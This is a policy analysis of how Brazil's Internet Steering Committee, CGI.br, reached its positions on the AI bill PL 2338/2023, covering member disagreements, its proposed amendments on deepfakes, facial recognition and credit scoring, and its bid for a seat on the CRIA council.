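CGI.br supports a general AI law and has asked the Chamber of Deputies to make the Senate's version stricter on several issues, including facial recognition, sexual deepfakes and credit scoring. It also wants a seat on CRIA, the advisory council proposed in both AI bills. Its members agreed on the seat far more easily than on the amendments.

### How the committee reaches a position

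CGI.br made AI a priority for 2024 to 2027 and has a working group on it. Staff advisers draft the committee's notes, sometimes from the group's sketches, and the full committee discusses and approves them. The committee approved its AI notes without counting votes. Its chair, Renata Mielli, took a text as agreed when nobody present objected, so a member can argue against a note and still count as having accepted it.

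On 30 June 2025 the committee published a note on sexual exploitation through the misuse of generative AI, which it addressed again in its amendments. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025), the committee discussed a first draft of a text on the AI bill in September and planned to finish it by email, but didn't. By November the Chamber seemed to be moving quickly, so staff brought the committee a short text limited to general principles.

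CGI.br consulted more widely that autumn on age checks for internet users. Before advising the justice ministry, it held two workshops with officials, UNESCO, civil society groups and online platforms. The minutes don't mention similar workshops on the AI bill.

### Support for a law, but not for the bill

CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), dated 14 November, backs AI regulation and calls the bill a "starting point" that needs improvement. The committee wants to keep the risk categories, welcomes ANPD as coordinator of the regulators, and asks for lighter duties for small firms, research institutions and new entrants. It says it will comment again once the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, presents his text.

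The cautious wording resulted from a disagreement. Alexandre Freire, who represents the telecoms regulator Anatel, feared that such a detailed law would discourage innovation and drive away investment. Cristiane Rauen of the industry ministry said that heavy rules imposed in advance could create barriers for Brazilian companies, which are already weak in the global AI industry. Henrique Faulhaber, a business member, objected that deputies were negotiating a new text nobody on the committee had seen, and that the only public version, the Senate's, was problematic. He suggested adding a caveat or waiting.

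Mielli, speaking for the science ministry, replied that the bill was balanced and that clear rules would help companies by giving them legal certainty. She also pointed to the investment planned under PBIA, but Rauen did not accept the plan as a substitute for support measures in the law itself. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, objected to wording that would suggest regulation holds back innovation. He argued that regulation influences which kinds of technology a country develops. Bianca Kremer, from civil society, defended the risk-based approach as consistent with international standards.

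The argument was largely about costs to Brazilian firms, but CGI.br records no estimate from either side of how many firms the bill would affect. Cetic.br's manager, Alexandre Barbosa, was at the same meeting to present a project with Portuguese-speaking African countries.

The final note mentions the importance of innovation and domestic industry, as Freire and Rauen wanted, and the need for changes to the bill, as Faulhaber wanted. Freire also obtained a sentence requiring the new system to respect the legal powers of sector regulators, such as Anatel. Mielli said the note supported a national AI law without endorsing this bill, which left the committee free to judge the new version. But in January she described the same document as a general note of support for the bill, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026).

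### The argument over haste

Ribeiro had still not published his text when the committee met on 23 January 2026, but staff proposed a detailed technical note because they expected a vote in February. The government and Ribeiro were trying to add tax breaks for data centres to the bill. The temporary measure that had created those tax breaks would expire on 25 February, before the committee's next meeting.

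Faulhaber opposed the technical note. He said that neither society nor the committee's working group had discussed AI regulation properly, and that the group had done little in the past year. He saw no sense in proposing detailed changes to provisions that Ribeiro's text might not contain.

Demi Getschko, NIC.br's chief executive, also warned against haste. He argued that CGI.br had earned its reputation through principled decisions. He said its ten principles for the internet came 20 years after the network was in wide use in Brazil, and that people had praised them for their restraint. He also wanted more attention to the individuals who commit crimes with AI.

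Mielli answered that the committee had been discussing the bill for a year, though not specifically in the working group, and that the proposals were limited adjustments to a public text. She thought the next note should be specific because a general one already existed. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, one of two outside experts at the meeting, gave her some support, reporting that Ribeiro was open to contributions but preferred concrete wording to concepts.

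Faulhaber's point about preparation had some merit. Both experts, Bioni and the law scholar Laura Schertel, favoured the bill. Later that day, when the committee discussed a reform of the civil code, it decided to invite specialists with differing views before taking a position. According to the minutes, one member, Percival Henriques, regretted that the AI bill did not deal with copyright. The Senate's version does have a section on it.

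The meeting ended with three documents:

- a public note asking for time before the vote
- a technical note on PL 6237/2025, the government's companion bill, with the request for a CRIA seat
- a technical note with amendments to PL 2338/2023

Nobody present objected, and members had until the following Monday to check the final wording. In the first document, CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026), the committee asks for "adequate time" between Ribeiro's text and the final vote but doesn't say how many days. It also calls legislation urgent, so both camps can find support in the note.

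CGI.br published the amendments in March. Staff had reasonably expected a vote in February, and staying silent would have been a serious mistake if they had been right. The vote did not take place, so the hurry looks unnecessary in hindsight. Cristiano Flôres, another business member, had predicted at the meeting that the bill would have to wait until after the elections.

### Did Getschko sign the industry letter?

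Getschko had already opposed rushing the bill. On 7 November 2023, he joined technology and business associations in signing *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta*, an open letter from the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial. They asked senators to extend the committee's work, wait for international talks to finish and leave more of the regulation to individual sectors. They also warned that the bill would be among the strictest AI laws in the world.

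He signed the letter as a professor at PUC-SP, a university in São Paulo, so it is evidence of his personal opinion, not of NIC.br's or CGI.br's position. Senators could easily have missed the difference, because he had appeared at a hearing as the head of NIC.br less than two weeks earlier (Senado Federal, 2023).

### The proposed amendments

In the technical note on PL 2338/2023, CGI.br praises the bill's general design, including its copyright section, and proposes changes to four articles. The table lists the main changes.

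| Subject | Senate's text | CGI.br's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment (Art. 12) | Optional | Compulsory, with simpler versions that regulators would define |
| Sexual imagery (Art. 13) | Bans AI intended for child sexual abuse material | Also bans AI intended for sexual images of anyone without their consent |
| Failure to prevent banned uses (Art. 13) | Developers must take preventive measures | Repeated failure could lead to a ban on the system |
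| Live biometric identification in public (Art. 13) | Banned, with four exceptions | Exceptions deleted, but regulators could create new ones under a specific law |
| Social scoring by the state (Art. 13) | Banned if "illegitimate or disproportionate" | Banned without that condition |
| Crime prediction from personal profiles (Art. 14) | On the high-risk list | Off the list, because Art. 13 already bans it |
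| Credit scoring (Art. 14) | Not named as high risk | High risk |
| AI for content moderation (Art. 77) | Left to separate legislation | Article deleted |

**Risk assessment.** CGI.br finds it contradictory for a risk-based law to let organisations skip the step that determines the risk. The step it has in mind is much simpler than a full impact assessment. A company would compare what its system does with the law's lists of banned and high-risk uses, perhaps on a form from the regulator.

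The argument is sound, but the duty would be broad. The amendment also covers organisations that only use AI, so many of the roughly 93,000 AI-using firms in Cetic.br's 2025 count would apparently have to assess each new system, as would smaller firms outside the survey. The EU rule that CGI.br cites for comparison is narrower, because it applies to providers whose systems fall under a high-risk category but who believe the systems are not high risk.

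**Sexual imagery.** CGI.br wants to protect adults as well as children, because women are the main victims. It cites a study by the campaign group My Image, My Choice, which found that women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. It also cites the online safety organisation SaferNet Brasil, which identified 16 cases with 72 victims in Brazilian schools.

A wider ban would not be enough on its own, because Article 13 applies to systems built "with the purpose" of causing the harm. CGI.br gives the example of the social network X's chatbot, Grok, which was accused in January 2026 of producing non-consensual sexual images on a large scale. Its developer could say that it built a general assistant, not a tool for abuse. Under the amendment, a regulator could still ban the system after proving in formal proceedings that the developer had repeatedly failed to prevent such use.

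This closes a gap, but slowly, since victims of the first failures would have to wait until repeated failures made a ban possible. A ban is also drastic for a product with many legitimate uses. Under CGI.br's wording, repeated failure "may" lead to a ban, which gives the regulator some discretion.

CGI.br argues that the Senate's exceptions for facial recognition, such as those for criminal investigations and missing people, cannot stay limited in practice. It says the police would have to monitor everyone all the time, because a camera can catch an offender in the act only if it is already running, and a judge can't order the recording of a crime that has already happened.

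CGI.br cites the research centre CESeC, which in December 2025 counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, potentially covering 87 million people. It also describes a system in Buenos Aires that was meant to find about 40,000 fugitives, but officials used it to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

Yet CGI.br's amendment would let regulators create new exceptions for public security, criminal prosecution and missing people, after public consultation and a risk assessment. These are largely the same purposes as the exceptions it removes, and CGI.br's objection to constant monitoring applies equally to them. "Public security" is also broader than some of the Senate's wording, which allows identification of people caught in the act only for crimes punishable by more than two years in prison.

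Another paragraph requires a specific law to govern any exceptions, with judicial control, human review and auditable records. If regulators have to wait for that law, the amendment amounts to a full ban until Congress acts; otherwise, they could allow more than the Senate did. The first reading fits CGI.br's reasoning better, but the text should state it explicitly, because police forces already using the technology would have reason to argue for the second.

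**Crime prediction.** Article 13 of the Senate's text bans crime prediction from personal profiles, but the text's high-risk list would allow it under certain conditions. CGI.br wants it removed from the list. It argues that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence and increase surveillance of groups that the police already watch closely, and that better technology cannot correct these problems.

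Even someone who disagrees with the ban should want the contradiction removed. CGI.br also criticises software that predicts where and when crimes will occur, but its amendment covers only predictions about people.

**Credit scoring.** Credit bureaus such as Serasa score practically the whole population, and the results can affect loans, insurance and job applications. Classifying credit scoring as high-risk would give people the right to an explanation and a way to contest their score. At the January meeting, Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, said that automated scoring could lead banks to restrict credit to poorer people.

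CGI.br illustrates the danger with labels such as "undisciplined consumers", which Serasa used in a product called Mosaic. Mosaic sorts consumers into market segments, so the labels are better evidence of how a bureau profiles people than of how it calculates a credit score. Cetic.br's survey of firms can't provide the missing evidence on credit scoring, because it leaves out the financial sector.

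**Content moderation.** CGI.br asks Congress to delete Article 77 so that regulators can consider whether moderation systems are high risk. Deletion would not itself classify them that way. CGI.br thinks regulators should have this power because moderation systems affect freedom of expression. Supporters of the article can also appeal to freedom of expression, since a regulator with power over moderation might influence what people are able to say. Under the government's companion bill, a council made up mostly of ministers would sit above that regulator. CGI.br does not discuss giving power over moderation to a regulator under such a council. It asks for coordination with Brazil's existing internet law and any future platform law. Faulhaber had warned in January about overlap with the committee's own work on social networks.

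### Cetic.br's data and the seat on CRIA

The technical note takes only one figure from Cetic.br, whose 2023 TIC Kids Online survey is cited for 90% of Brazilians aged 9 to 17 using the internet. The figure indicates how many children could come across sexual deepfakes, but doesn't measure how many have. CGI.br relies on SaferNet, CESeC and campaign groups for evidence of the harms.

CGI.br drew more on Cetic.br's data for its November 2025 advice on age checks than for its AI amendments. The data showed that many children below the platforms' minimum age use social networks, which is direct evidence that asking users to state their age doesn't work. No Cetic.br survey measures police use of facial recognition or sexual deepfakes in a comparable way, so CGI.br had less evidence for its AI amendments.

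CGI.br relies more on the surveys in its request for a seat on CRIA. In its note on PL 6237/2025, CGI.br (2026) matches each of the council's five proposed functions with something it or NIC.br already does. For the first, providing input for AI policy, it cites Cetic.br's indicators on AI use and OBIA. For the others, it cites its record of advising on internet laws, its public events and its training courses. CGI.br already has a seat on the national data protection council, which offers a precedent.

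The case for making CGI.br a member of CRIA is good on expertise but weaker on representation. CRIA is supposed to bring in civil society, business and people affected by AI, whereas CGI.br's representative might have to speak for a committee in which the federal government already has strong influence. CRIA can also use Cetic.br's statistics without having CGI.br as a member, because they are public. The note also treats "CGI.br/NIC.br" as a single institution, and so uses Cetic.br's reputation for reliable data to argue for giving more influence to CGI.br, a political body.

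Members saw little problem with giving CGI.br a role in the new system, and Faulhaber and Getschko supported it despite their doubts about the technical note. The committee said less clearly who should lead the system. It welcomed ANPD as coordinator in November and again in the technical note, but its comments on the companion bill describe the ministerial council above ANPD without supporting or opposing it.

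### Later notes and the Chamber's text

CGI.br kept advising Congress on related subjects. Bucco (2026) reports in *CGI.br traça diretrizes para PLs sobre violência de gênero no ambiente digital* that it published a technical note in July 2026 on bills about online violence against women, proposing changes to definitions, platform liability and protection for victims. On 17 September it released 46 guidelines for regulating social networks, according to Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026). It also issued a second guide to the internet and elections that emphasizes generative AI, according to Folha Democrata's *CGIbr lança segunda edição do Guia Internet, Democracia e Eleições*. Flôres and Evangelista had both asked in January for more work on AI in elections.

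None of CGI.br's proposals has visibly affected the AI bill, because the Chamber has not produced a text that could include them. The special committee still had the bill on 3 August, according to Senado Federal (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing it, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The delay gave society the extra time CGI.br had requested, but the Chamber's president cited other reasons for the delay.

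When Ribeiro's version of the bill appears, some similarities to CGI.br's note will be weak evidence of its influence. More organisations had to carry out the risk assessment before the Senate weakened the requirement in November 2024, so he could restore that duty without having read the note. On facial recognition, CGI.br draws on a 2023 paper by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which Ribeiro could also have used. If he included the paragraph inspired by Grok, that would be better evidence, especially if he kept its unusual test of repeated failure proven in formal proceedings.
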